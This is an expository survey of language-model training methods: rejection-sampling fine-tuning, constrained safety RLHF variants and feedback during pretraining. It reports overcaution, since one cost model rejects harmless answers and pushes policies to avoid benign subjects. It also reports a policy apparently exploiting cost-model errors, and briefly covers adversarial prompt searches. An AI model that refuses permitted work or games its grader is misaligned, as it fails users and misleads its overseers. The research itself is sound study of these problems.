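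| Method | Judge | Responses kept | Model fine-tuned in each round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STaR | Answer key | One correct attempt per problem, with a hint if needed | Original |
| RAFT | Reward function | The highest-scoring one per prompt | Latest |
| ReST | Numerical score | All above a rising threshold | Latest |
| ReST-EM | Answer key or tests | Up to 10 correct ones per problem | Original |

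### Using a written critique to get better samples

All four methods depend on the model writing good responses, either unaided or, in STaR's case, when told the answer. Questions about taste or tact have no answer key, but people can explain what is wrong with a response. Scheurer and colleagues proposed imitation learning from language feedback in 2022 and developed it in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023). A person writes a critique of the model's first response. The model then writes several revisions with the critique in its input, and an automatic measure selects the one that best follows the critique. Fine-tuning trains the model to produce that revision from the original prompt alone.

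In 2022, Scheurer and colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-3 with only 100 written critiques brought its summaries to roughly human level. In the 2023 experiments, training on critiques and comparisons together worked better than training on either alone.

A critique can make a very unlikely response likely by changing the model's input, as STaR's hint does. The model then learns to produce that response without the critique. Best-of-$n$, by contrast, multiplies a response's probability by at most $n$, so a response with a one-in-a-million chance remains very unlikely after a round with 64 samples. But a person has to write the critique, which takes longer than picking the better of two responses, and the model has to be capable enough to act on it.

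### Llama 2-Chat and later models

OpenAI had already sold a model fine-tuned on highly rated samples, text-davinci-002, but published little about how it worked. Meta was much more open about Llama 2-Chat, and *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes its training in detail. Annotators wrote prompts and chose between pairs of responses, making more than 1.4 million comparisons. Meta used these comparisons and public data to train two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, which then rated responses in place of people.

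The comparisons arrived in weekly batches, and Meta used them to train five successive versions of the chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. For each version, the 70-billion-parameter model wrote several answers to every prompt, the best available reward model picked one, and Meta fine-tuned on the chosen answers. Annotators then compared responses from the newest version, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of text. Until the fourth version, Touvron and colleagues used only this selection method. After that, they also ran PPO on the resulting model before sampling again.

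Only the largest model generated the samples. The smaller ones, with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters, learned from its selected answers, so they imitated a stronger model instead of their own best answers. Singh and colleagues found that their smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from the larger model's solutions than from its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the problems.

By about the third version, Meta's reward models scored Llama 2-Chat above ChatGPT more than half the time for both helpfulness and safety. Meta had not yet introduced PPO, so selection alone had produced the improvement over the supervised model. But the same kind of reward model had guided training, so the scores may have been biased towards Llama 2-Chat. In the human evaluation of helpfulness, the finished 70-billion-parameter model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, but its training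 had included PPO, and nobody had tested a version trained by selection alone with the same raters.

Developers still use this step to train reasoning models, often to combine the results of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used it between two stages of reinforcement learning when training R1. The OneRec Team at the video company Kuaishou, in *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), uses it to combine skills from separate domains. OneReason is a language model that recommends videos, products, advertisements and live streams, and can reason about a user's interests first. Reasoning initially made its recommendations worse when the team trained it on all the domains together by reinforcement learning, but helped consistently when they trained it on one domain at a time. They therefore train for each domain first, then use either rejection-sampling fine-tuning or a form of distillation to balance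 the domains in a single model. Imitation suits this task because the examples can come from several models, as Llama 2-Chat's smaller versions had shown.

### Easy prompts crowd out hard ones

If a developer draws the same number of samples for every prompt, most of the examples that pass come from prompts the model already handles well. Suppose the model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. With 32 samples each, the first contributes about 29 training examples and the second about three. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a 72% chance of contributing nothing. Most of the training is then on problems where the model has little left to learn.

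Exact EM avoids this imbalance because its objective adds up the log probability of success on each prompt, which gives every prompt equal weight however many of its samples pass. The imbalance appears when a developer pools all the accepted responses and weights them equally.

Singh and colleagues limited this imbalance by keeping at most 10 solutions per problem, which would reduce the ratio in the example from 29:3 to 10:3. Their largest gains came on mathematics problems that the original model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, so the method did not only improve results on easy problems. But a cap can't help with problems for which the model finds no correct solutions.

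STaR's hints were meant for those problems, but Singh and colleagues later found in early experiments that hints led to many more solutions with the correct answer and faulty reasoning, which checking against the answer key could not detect. Zelikman and colleagues found the same problem when they instead drew more varied samples by raising the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling. At temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, their model reached more correct answers by bad reasoning, and training on these made the model worse. Singh and colleagues sampled at 0.7 without this problem, perhaps because their models were much stronger, and a model that reasons well is less likely to reach the right answer by accident.

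More recent work gives hard prompts more samples. Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, ask how to divide a fixed total of $N$ samples so that the training gradient is as precise as possible. Let $p_i$ be the share of samples that pass for prompt $i$, $n_i$ the number of samples it receives, and $G_i$ the typical size of the gradient from one accepted response. With every prompt weighted equally, the variance of the estimated gradient is at most

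$$\sum_i \frac{G_i^2}{p_i\,n_i}, \qquad\text{which is smallest when}\qquad n_i \propto \frac{G_i}{\sqrt{p_i}}.$$

A prompt needs more samples if few of them pass or if each accepted response would change the model a lot. In the example, if the gradients are of equal size, the harder problem should get three times as many samples as the easier one. Out of 64 samples, the easier problem gets 16 and yields about 14 correct solutions, while the harder one gets 48 and yields about 5. The rule alone would give most of the samples to prompts that the model can't solve or that have a wrong answer in the key. Yao and colleagues therefore add a term that reduces a prompt's allocation towards zero as its pass rate approaches zero.

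$p_i$ and $G_i$ are not known beforehand, so the algorithm estimates them from a trial batch of samples for each prompt, sets the allocation, trains for ten steps and then estimates them again. Yao and colleagues added this to RAFT++, a version of RAFT with some of PPO's safeguards, and used an automatic checker as the judge. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 36.4% to 39.6%, and training needed a quarter to a half as many update steps. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the average rose only from 49.06% to 49.13%. The count of update steps leaves out the trial samples. In the run with the fourfold speed-up, each trial used as many samples as the allocation based on it, so the saving in total computation must have been smaller.

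### Variety shrinks over rounds

In the four-answer example, each further round of filtering left less variety. This makes the responses less interesting and also limits how much later rounds can improve their quality, because best-of-$n$ gains nothing when all $n$ responses are the same.

When an answer key judges the samples, the loss of variety seems modest. Singh and colleagues measured pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. A model that had merely narrowed its output would do better than the original on the first attempt but fall behind when both had many attempts. Their fine-tuned model did better at every $k$ they tested, although its lead was typically largest for a single attempt. When the most common answer among 64 attempts was taken as final, it scored 48.8%, compared with 44.0% for the original. An answer key is the favourable case because it gives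 every correct solution the same score.

Llama 2-Chat's reward models did favour some kinds of text, and the effects were easier to see there. The third version of the chat model was trained only on samples from the second, and it was worse than earlier versions at some tasks, such as writing rhyming lines. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training set. Touvron and colleagues write that this improved performance considerably and fixed the problem, but they give no figures. Ferbach and colleagues' result about mixing in reference data suggests why this could work, since training on older samples keeps some probability on kinds of text that the latest model has nearly stopped writing.

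Touvron and colleagues also had to change the temperature as training went on. For a model that had been through RLHF, they found the best temperature for drawing 10 to 100 samples was between 1.2 and 1.3. A temperature of 1 samples from the model's own probabilities, and higher values make unlikely words more common. This higher setting suggests that the model's output had become more uniform. Raising the temperature gives the judge more varied responses to choose from, but it also produces more bad ones, so this helps only if the judge can recognise them.

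STaR and ReST-EM start each round from the original model. This removes the effects of earlier fine-tuning, but the new training examples still come from the latest model and have already lost some of their variety.

Selection can also affect how confident a model is. *EpiCaR* (2026), a paper on reasoning and uncertainty, describes STaR as prioritizing accuracy, often while making calibration (the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right) much worse. Training only on successes could plausibly cause this, because the training data include many examples of reasoning that reaches a correct answer but none where the right response was to express doubt.

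## Does a limit on measured harm hold in use?

A model can meet its limit on harm in training and still give users harmful answers. The limit usually applies to an average cost, which the developer estimates from a sample of prompts. It works only if the cost model detects harm and the optimiser brings the average down. Researchers have found problems at each of these points and proposed fixes, but fixing one generally doesn't fix the others.

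### Averages can hide harmful responses

Suppose a model answers ten prompts, and the cost model gives nine answers a cost of −1 and the tenth a cost of +8. The average is −0.1, so the model satisfies a limit of zero even though one answer in ten is harmful. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". It happens because Safe RLHF's cost model gives safe answers negative scores, which offset the positive scores of harmful ones.

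A model can meet a limit on average cost even when many of its responses exceed that limit. When Peng and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with Safe RLHF, its responses to the test prompts had an average cost of −6.92, well below the limit of zero, but the same cost model scored 23% of them above zero. In another experiment, they started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training under a limit on the average did not make it any safer.

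Their method, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), replaces the cost $c$ with $\max(c, 0)$, so a safe response counts as zero however low its score. In the ten-answer example, the average becomes 0.8. A model can now meet a limit of zero only if none of its responses has a positive cost.

RePO uses PPO and treats safe and unsafe responses differently. For a response with a cost of zero or less, the update only raises the reward. For any other response, it raises $(r - \lambda c)/(1+\lambda)$. The weight $\lambda$ then changes according to

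$$\lambda_{k+1} = \min\big(\lambda_k + \alpha\,\overline{\max(c,0)},\; \lambda_{\max}\big),$$

where the bar denotes the average over the batch. This weight never falls, because the average of $\max(c,0)$ is never below zero. For the same reason, no policy can be strictly within the limit, as the usual theory of Lagrange multipliers requires. The cap $\lambda_{\max}$ stops the weight from growing out of control, but it also means that training does not fully enforce the limit. With a finite weight and a KL penalty, the ideal policy still gives some probability to every harmful response that the reference model might produce.

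On Safe RLHF's prompts, the published cost model rated 91.46% of RePO's responses safe for Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 76.74% of Safe RLHF's. For Alpaca-7B, the figures were 96.08% and 90.58%. GPT-4 rated responses to a mostly different set of prompts, and its figures for Alpaca-7B were lower, at 72.03% for RePO and 51.16% for Safe RLHF. RePO's responses also had higher average rewards than Safe RLHF's. The reward and cost models were trained on human labels, but no people judged the finished models.

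A developer can also limit the whole distribution of costs. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the trained model's costs with the reference model's at every quantile. The quantile $Q(q)$ is the cost that a share $q$ of responses do not exceed, so the worst tenth of responses lie above $Q(0.9)$. The trained model's costs are stochastically smaller if none of its quantiles is higher than the reference model's matching quantile. This comparison does not need a meaningful zero, because adding a constant to every cost shifts both models' quantiles equally.

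Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), aims for this condition but imposes a weaker one:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q),\,0\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa.$$

The integral adds up the reductions in cost at quantiles where the trained model has improved and ignores the increases where it has got worse. Suppose the reference model's costs are 0 for nine answers and 2 for the tenth, and the trained model's are again −1 and +8. With equal weights $w$, the integral is 0.9, because costs have fallen by 1 over nine tenths of the distribution. The rise from 2 to 8 doesn't count, so the model passes for any $\kappa$ up to 0.9.

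If all the weight is on the worst tenth, the integral is zero and the model fails. This weighting corresponds to conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst share of outcomes. RAD's theory guarantees that the chosen measure of risk falls by at least $\kappa$, minus any deterioration in the quantiles that have weight. The paper reports that this deterioration typically approaches zero as training converges.

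Chittepu and colleagues tested seven weightings on Qwen2.5-3B, with reward and cost models trained on BeaverTails, a public set of preference labels. The cost model rated 93% of Safe RLHF's responses safe, compared with 92% of RAD's with equal weights and 97% with the CVaR weighting, which made responses somewhat less helpful. Two weightings that rise smoothly towards the worst responses reached about 96% and were roughly as helpful as Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts absent from training, GPT-4o-mini judged one of these two less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.0% of comparisons and more harmful in 19.9%. It judged RAD with equal weights less harmful than Safe RLHF in 38.0% and more harmful in 39.8%. These differences are modest, given how much the results varied over three training runs. They suggest that the benefit comes from giving the worst responses more weight, and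 that comparing whole distributions adds little by itself.

### From a sample of prompts to all prompts

The average cost on a set of prompts is only an estimate of the average over everything users might ask. If the developer also trained the policy on those prompts, the estimate is likely to be too low, because the policy may have learned responses specific to them.

High-confidence RLHF (HC-RLHF), which Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, introduced, adds a statistical test on prompts that training never used. The developer chooses a limit $\tau$ and an acceptable probability of error $\delta$, then divides the prompts into a training set and a test set. After training, the model answers each of the $m$ test prompts and the cost model scores the answers. With $\bar c$ as the average score and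 $s$ as the standard deviation, the upper confidence bound is

$$U = \bar c + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m},$$

where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. If $U \le \tau$, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might keep the old model or collect more data.

Suppose $\tau = 0$, $\delta = 0.1$, and the test answers have an average cost of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 6. The bound is 0.27 with 100 answers, so the model fails, but −0.11 with 400, so the model passes. To improve the chances of passing, training uses a stricter constraint that adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost.

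The algorithm is guaranteed to have at most a probability $\delta$ of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds $\tau$. With $\delta = 0.1$, if every trained model had a true average just above the limit, up to 10% would pass, and all of those would be over it. The guarantee therefore does not mean that a model that passes has a 90% chance of being within the limit. The proof assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is a reasonable approximation for large samples. When the scores have known bounds, Hoeffding's inequality gives a more conservative test without that assumption.

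The guarantee also covers only the average score, so individual responses can still exceed the limit. HC-RLHF's cost model is trained only on comparisons, so its zero is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every score would leave the comparisons unchanged but could turn a pass into a failure. To make the test meaningful to people outside the project, a developer would first have to anchor the score to labels.

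To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 examples, with $\tau = 0$ and $\delta = 0.1$. Every model passed the test, and none exceeded the limit on a large held-out set. Thirty runs without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, at 95% confidence. The test never had a bad model to reject, so the experiment is stronger evidence about the cautious training than about the test.

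Another experiment used Llama 3.2 3B, with 72,000 examples for training and 4,000 for the test. HC-RLHF met all five limits tested, from 0 to −12, whereas Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. These results come from a single run for each limit, and a developer could also have given Safe RLHF a safety margin by training it to a lower limit than required. GPT-4 compared the two methods' responses to 100 prompts and found HC-RLHF's less harmful in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%.

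The test also assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. In the ten-answer example, if the kind of prompt that produced the cost of +8 grows from 10% to 15% of use, the average cost rises from −0.1 to +0.35, although neither the model nor any score has changed. Such growth is likely if people discover that a kind of prompt produces harmful answers and share it.

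The same assumption matters when a developer sets the weight on harm after training. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) estimate this weight, $\lambda$, on a small set of calibration prompts and use $r - \lambda c$ to choose among a frozen model's responses. They prove a bound on the error in $\lambda$ from using a finite sample, but warn that the calibration prompts may not match those the model receives in use.

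### When the optimiser misses the limit

Even with the right measure and enough data, training may not respond to the multiplier as intended. GRPO, which many developers now use in place of PPO, is especially prone to this, because it divides each score's distance from the group's mean by the group's standard deviation. The obvious way to add a constraint is to combine reward and cost into one score and standardise the result:

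$$S_i = (1-\lambda)\,r_i - \lambda c_i, \qquad A_i = \frac{S_i - \bar S}{\sigma_S}.$$

The trouble is that $\sigma_S$ depends on $\lambda$. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that changing the weight on one constraint therefore also changes how strongly the other signals affect the update. Their method, Constrained GRPO, standardises the reward and the cost separately before combining them:

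$$A_i = (1-\lambda)\,\frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r} - \lambda\,\frac{c_i - \bar c}{\sigma_c}.$$

A group of the four answers from the earlier example illustrates the difference. Their rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and only D has a cost, which is 1. A and C are both harmless, but C is more helpful. The table gives C's advantage minus A's, which measures how strongly training favours C over A, and D's advantage.

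| Weight on harm, $\lambda$ | C over A, combined first | C over A, standardised first | D, combined first | D, standardised first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| 50% | 2.41 | 0.89 | 0.90 | −0.20 |
| 75% | 2.41 | 0.45 | −0.90 | −0.96 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.18 | −1.69 | −1.42 |

When the weight on harm rises from 0% to 75%, the weight on reward falls to a quarter. The preference for C over A also falls to a quarter if reward and harm are standardised separately, but grows by a third if they are combined into one score first. This is because the penalty cancels D's high reward and narrows the spread of the combined scores, and dividing by a smaller spread magnifies the remaining differences. In another group the spread might widen instead, so the same multiplier can have different effects on different prompts.

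Separate standardisation also penalises rare violations more heavily. A single harmful response gets a standardised harm score of 1.73 in a group of four but 3.87 in a group of 16. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not exactly preserve the original constrained objective. The multiplier can still bring the violation rate to its limit, because it keeps adjusting while the measured rate is above or below that limit, but it can no longer be read as the shadow price of harm in the original units. If every response in a group breaks the rule, neither version discourages breaking it, because GRPO only compares responses within the group.

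None of the experiments measured harmful text. In a small grid world, rule-based checks counted how often an agent stepped on lava or ran its battery low, with a limit of 1% for each. Combining the scores before standardising them drove both rates close to zero, lower than the limits required, even though the multipliers were small. Standardising the scores before combining them let both rates rise towards their limits.

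The researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan driving routes, aiming for 99% compliance with each rule. On real scenes, the model stayed within the drivable area 88.7% of the time with a combined score and 92.8% with separate standardisation, still short of the 99% target.

The third test used school mathematics problems. The reward favoured short answers, and the constraint was correctness, judged by an automatic checker. With separate standardisation, models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters answered correctly 71.2%, 80.2% and 88.7% of the time, compared with 64.0%, 75.1% and 73.1% with a combined score. PPO with a multiplier did worse than Constrained GRPO at the two smaller sizes but slightly better at the largest, with 89.1%.

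Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, would remove the moving multiplier altogether. Their objection is that theory guarantees only the average behaviour of the policies that such a method passes through, but a developer has to release one of them. They propose to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\,\max\big(\mathbb{E}[c] - d,\; 0\big)$$

with a fixed $\lambda$. Unlike an ordinary fixed penalty, this one disappears once the average cost is within the limit $d$, so the weight only has to be large enough. In the four-answer example with a 5% limit on harm, any $\lambda$ of at least 2.65 makes the ideal share of harmful answers exactly 5%. A weight of 10 would work and would still be large enough if D's reward rose from 3 to 5. An ordinary penalty of 10 would cut D to 0.003%, far below the limit.

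Pandit and colleagues' theorem covers a policy with no KL penalty, and in that case the weight $\lambda$ may have to be very large. The policy that solves the constrained problem incurs no penalty for exceeding the limit, so the policy that maximizes reward minus this penalty must score at least as well. If rewards span a range of $R$, breaking the limit can gain at most $R$, so the average cost can exceed the limit by at most $R/\lambda$. With a range of 10, this bound guarantees an excess of at most 0.01 only if the weight is at least 1,000. Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate weight by experiment, without reference to the range of rewards. The theorem also describes the best possible policy, which PPO may not find.

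This penalty's formula resembles RePO's, but RePO removes negative costs before averaging. Certifiable Safe RLHF averages first, so it would not penalise the model with nine costs of −1 and one of +8. Pandit and colleagues state that they enforce safety on average, not for each response.

### When the cost model is wrong

All these methods depend on the cost model's scores. In the four-answer example, suppose the cost model wrongly gives the dangerous answer D a cost of 0. Measured harm is then zero, the multiplier stays at zero, and D keeps the 42.7% share it would have with no limit. A stricter limit or a larger test set wouldn't help, because both would use the same wrong score.

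None of the theoretical results concerns human judgments of harm, and only one of the five studies that trained models under these constraints had people check the outcome.

| Method | What the theory covers | Who or what judged the results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RePO | A strict limit on the cost score | Cost model, GPT-4 |
| RAD | The average or the upper tail of the cost score | Cost model, GPT-4o-mini |
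| HC-RLHF | The average cost score on prompts like those in the test | Cost model, GPT-4 |
| Constrained GRPO | How updates respond to the multipliers | Simulator rules, answer checks |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | The average cost score of the best possible policy | Cost model, people |

Pandit and colleagues argue that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts more to alarming words than to meaning. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the cost model scores a response that says to call a locksmith or wait as unsafe. They attribute this to the comparisons used in training, which require the model to rank one of two harmless responses as worse. With $k$ responses to a prompt, there are $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a safe response's score above zero, the threshold for unsafe. A model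 that can assign any scores could rank all the safe responses and still keep them below zero, but the problem is plausible for a real network with limited training.

Their own cost model is a plain classifier. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 2,500 prompts and responses that people had labelled safe or unsafe. A response counted as unsafe if its information could help someone cause harm, whatever the user's apparent intent. They then trained a policy with Safe RLHF's setup, except for the new cost model and the fixed penalty.

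Human experts checked the new policy's responses to 1,000 prompts. The new cost model rated 898 of the responses safe, but the experts judged 56 of those unsafe. Those 56 are 5.6% of all the responses, so they would exceed a 5% limit on real harm even if the developer replaced every response that the cost model had flagged.

The cost models differed most in how many harmless responses they rejected. The new model passed 786 of the Safe RLHF policy's responses, and the experts judged 72 of those unsafe. Safe RLHF's cost model passed only 94 of the same responses, 8 of them unsafe. About 9% of the responses each model passed were unsafe, but Safe RLHF's model rejected at least 628 that the experts considered safe. Training a policy against such a score would push it to avoid harmless subjects.

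The choice of prompts probably explains much of this. In Peng and colleagues' tests, a Safe RLHF cost model passed 90.58% of a Safe RLHF policy's responses to prompts from the project's dataset. On Pandit and colleagues' prompts, which included many disguised requests and harmless questions with sensitive words, the figure was 9.4%. The two groups may have used different releases of the models, but a gap this large suggests that a threshold that works on familiar prompts can be nearly useless on others.

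A better cost model can still overrate the policy trained against it. XSTest is a set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that contain alarming words. On this test, the new cost model scored its own policy 0.96, while people scored it 0.92. For the Safe RLHF policy, the scores were closer, at 0.91 and 0.89. The difference is small, but it is what we would expect if the policy had learned to give some responses that the cost model wrongly scores as safe, as happens with reward models.

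People also compared the two policies' responses to 1,172 prompts, including attempts to get around the safeguards. They judged the new policy's response less harmful 677 times and Safe RLHF's 455 times, with 40 ties. For helpfulness, they preferred the new policy's response 602 times and Safe RLHF's 503 times. This is the best evidence among these studies that a change in training reduced harm as people see it. We can't tell from it how much the fixed penalty contributed, because the cost model had changed too.

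In theory, a developer could also plan for errors in the cost model. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst objective in a chosen set. If the set contained many plausible cost functions, the policy would have to be safe under all of them. This helps only if the set includes something close to the true cost, and a kind of harm that nobody anticipated may lie outside it. They report that their algorithm converged in a language-model experiment, but the experiment did not test whether the method protects against errors in the cost model. It used Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter model, and varied only the weight on a single cost function, which amounts to ordinary constrained training.

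A more direct fix is to apply a test like HC-RLHF's to human verdicts instead of cost scores. If people judge 300 randomly chosen responses and find none harmful, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful responses is below about 1%. The guarantee would cover harm as those people judge it, for prompts like the ones sampled. But to show with the same confidence that fewer than one response in 10,000 is harmful, people would have to judge about 30,000 responses without finding a harmful one, and they would have to start again whenever the model or its users changed substantially.

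## Should feedback enter during pretraining?

Developers apply a limit on harm, like ordinary RLHF, after pretraining. By then the model has learned from much of the internet, including its abuse and errors, and the feedback has to suppress some of what it learned. Developers can introduce control codes earlier by putting them in the pretraining data, as Keskar and colleagues did with CTRL's source labels.

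Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, argue that using feedback during pretraining keeps a model from learning bad behaviour it would later have to unlearn. They cite evidence that language models resist forgetting their training data, and that larger models resist more. Fine-tuning is also shorter than pretraining, taking between 0.1% and 1.6% of the training budget in the earlier projects they mention.

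There are also good reasons to wait until fine-tuning. People can judge a few thousand responses for fine-tuning, but labeling the billions of sentences used in pretraining requires software. Ideas about what counts as harmful change, and repeating fine-tuning costs far less than repeating pretraining. A base model trained on a lot of bad text can also recognize it, which may make it easier to teach the model to avoid it.

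A developer could instead delete the bad text before training, but that can also remove a lot of good text. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) describes filtering the web corpus C4 at three toxicity thresholds. The loosest kept 85% of the documents, the next 57% and the strictest 22%.

### Five ways to use scores in pretraining

Korbak and colleagues pretrained small models of 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens of text each. They set three tasks. The first was to avoid toxic text, as scored by Detoxify, a classifier trained on people's ratings of online comments. The second was to avoid personal information, such as names, email addresses and phone numbers, which a detector found mostly by matching patterns. The third was to write Python code that follows PEP 8, the language's style guide. A standard program counted the violations. These tools scored every sentence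 of text or line of code.

The researchers compared standard training with five objectives that use the scores. In the table, $x$ is a sentence or line, $R$ is its score (higher is better), $t$ is a threshold, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that the developer tunes.

| Objective | What training maximises |
| --- | --- |
| Standard | $\log \pi(x)$ |
| Filtering | $\log \pi(x)$, but only in documents whose average score is above $t$ |
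| Conditional training | $\log \pi(c, x)$, where the token $c$ means "good" if $R \ge t$ and "bad" otherwise |
| Unlikelihood | $\log \pi(x)$ if $R > t$; otherwise $\alpha \log(1-\pi)$, summed over the tokens of $x$ |
| Reward-weighted regression | $e^{R/\beta} \log \pi(x)$ |
| Advantage-weighted regression | The same, with $R - V$ in place of $R$, where $V$ is a predicted score |

After conditional training, the model generates text starting from the "good" token. Korbak and colleagues found that labelling each sentence or line worked much better than labelling whole documents. If one sentence in a 20-sentence article is abusive, a single label for the article would be wrong for either that sentence or the other 19. A filter that works on whole documents has the same problem.

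Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of every token in a bad sentence, including harmless ones such as "the". Reward-weighted regression still trains the model to imitate bad text, but less strongly than harmless text. With $\beta = 1$, a sentence that is certainly toxic has a score of $-1$ and gets 37% of the weight of a harmless one.

The researchers drew 4,096 unprompted samples from each model. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after standard training and 0.0011 after conditional training, about a thirteenth as high. The scores for conditional training and filtering were still falling when training ended, so more data might have lowered them further.

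As a rough measure of lost ability, they also estimated how far each model's output distribution was from that of a much more capable model (GPT-3 for text, Codex for code). Every feedback objective except conditional training was beaten by another on both measures at once in at least one of the three tasks. Filtering removed slightly more style violations than conditional training, but it lost the most ability on the code and personal-information tasks. Unlikelihood training made a large difference only to toxicity. The two weighted objectives improved little on standard training and still lost ability.

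Conditional training roughly matched standard training on tests of reading and language understanding, but the feedback objectives fell further behind on the HumanEval programming problems. Only filtering caught up with standard training, and only when the models had 100 attempts at each problem. Filtering and both weighted objectives matched or beat conditional training on HumanEval. Conditional training also made the output somewhat less varied, although none of the models collapsed into repetition.

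Another language model then searched over ten rounds for prompts that would elicit bad text. After the last round, conditional training's scores for toxicity and personal information were up to ten times lower than standard training's. But every model's scores kept rising without a clear plateau, so the tenth round doesn't show the worst that a persistent attacker could achieve. Unlikelihood training did by far the best on toxicity and the worst on personal information.

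The same automatic scorers supplied the feedback and graded the results, so these experiments don't show whether people would have noticed the improvements. Only the toxicity scorer was trained on people's judgments of harm, and Python style has little to do with harm. The three tasks are better evidence that a model can learn from text labelled as bad without reproducing it, whatever the labels measure.

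### Earlier feedback, or just more of it

To compare early and late feedback, Korbak and colleagues took the standard models 50% and 90% of the way through training and applied each feedback objective to the rest of the data. On the personal-information task, conditional training from the start reached a score of 0.0013. The best runs with late feedback reached 0.0018 when feedback started halfway and 0.0023 when it started at 90%. (The paper reports 3.3 billion tokens of feedback for the 90% run here, but 300 million in its description of the set-up.) The adversarial search needed ten rounds to raise the score of the model trained with feedback from the start to a level that a late-trained model reached after one.

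The late models received feedback later and on less text, either half or a tenth as much. The experiment can't separate the effects of timing and quantity, and the researchers themselves conclude that alignment depends closely on the quantity of feedback. A cleaner test would give two models the same number of labelled tokens, one at the beginning of training and the other at the end. In practice, the difference in quantity may still favour pretraining, because it uses most of the text.

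They also tried late reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but left out those runs because the results weren't competitive with supervised fine-tuning. The paper therefore compares only early and late supervised training, and gives no evidence that early labels work better than a well-tuned version of the RLHF that most developers use.

Labels added during pretraining could not replace RLHF by themselves. A model that perfectly imitates the good part of its pretraining text will write polite web pages, but it won't necessarily answer a question.

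### Labels in larger models

Google added control tokens to a fraction of PaLM 2's pretraining data. Korbak and colleagues mention this in their conclusion as follow-up work with good results on toxicity. If labeling part of the text is enough, feedback during pretraining requires considerably less scoring.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, used existing labels, the domain names of the source websites. They put the domain name before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so that the finished model would also work without it. Without this last stage, a model tested without domain names averaged only 50.3% on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for standard training and 56.7% for the two-stage method.

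These figures are for models with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens. Standard training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so the labels reduced the data needed by a third. The method also helped at 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, though the researchers had the resources to run each experiment only once. Replacing every domain name with a random string worked just as well. The benefit during training therefore seems to come from showing the model which documents belong together, rather than from what the labels mean.

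The meaning of a domain name did help when people used the model. Given Wikipedia's domain name and no other prompt, the labelled model wrote text that Detoxify scored as several times less toxic than the standard model's. The labelled model's accuracy on common-sense questions was 60.9% with the name of a trivia site and 53.6% with the name of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. A domain name isn't a human judgment, and Gao and colleagues did not study the effect of later post-training. But their results are reassuring about whether early labels hinder learning, because the labelled models learned more from the same text.

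In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) came closer to labelling harm. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on web text that software had rated for safety. The judgements again came mainly from a machine, since GPT-4 had labelled the 10,000 examples used to train their classifier. They rewrote moderately unsafe texts with an explanation of the risks, and turned the worst ones into moral lessons and into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request.

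They also inserted a warning tag at random points in unsafe passages, at about 5% of the positions. Unlike a "good" token, this tag marks text to avoid. To steer the model away from harmful text during generation, an algorithm called SafeBeam keeps several candidate continuations and, at each step, discards the half that the model predicts are most likely to be followed by the tag.

All the models then went through instruction tuning that included safety examples, and all seemed safe afterwards. Differences appeared when the researchers fine-tuned them again on harmless school mathematics problems. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests.

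| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest texts | 43.8% |
| Safest texts and rewritten unsafe ones | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons added | 20.0% |
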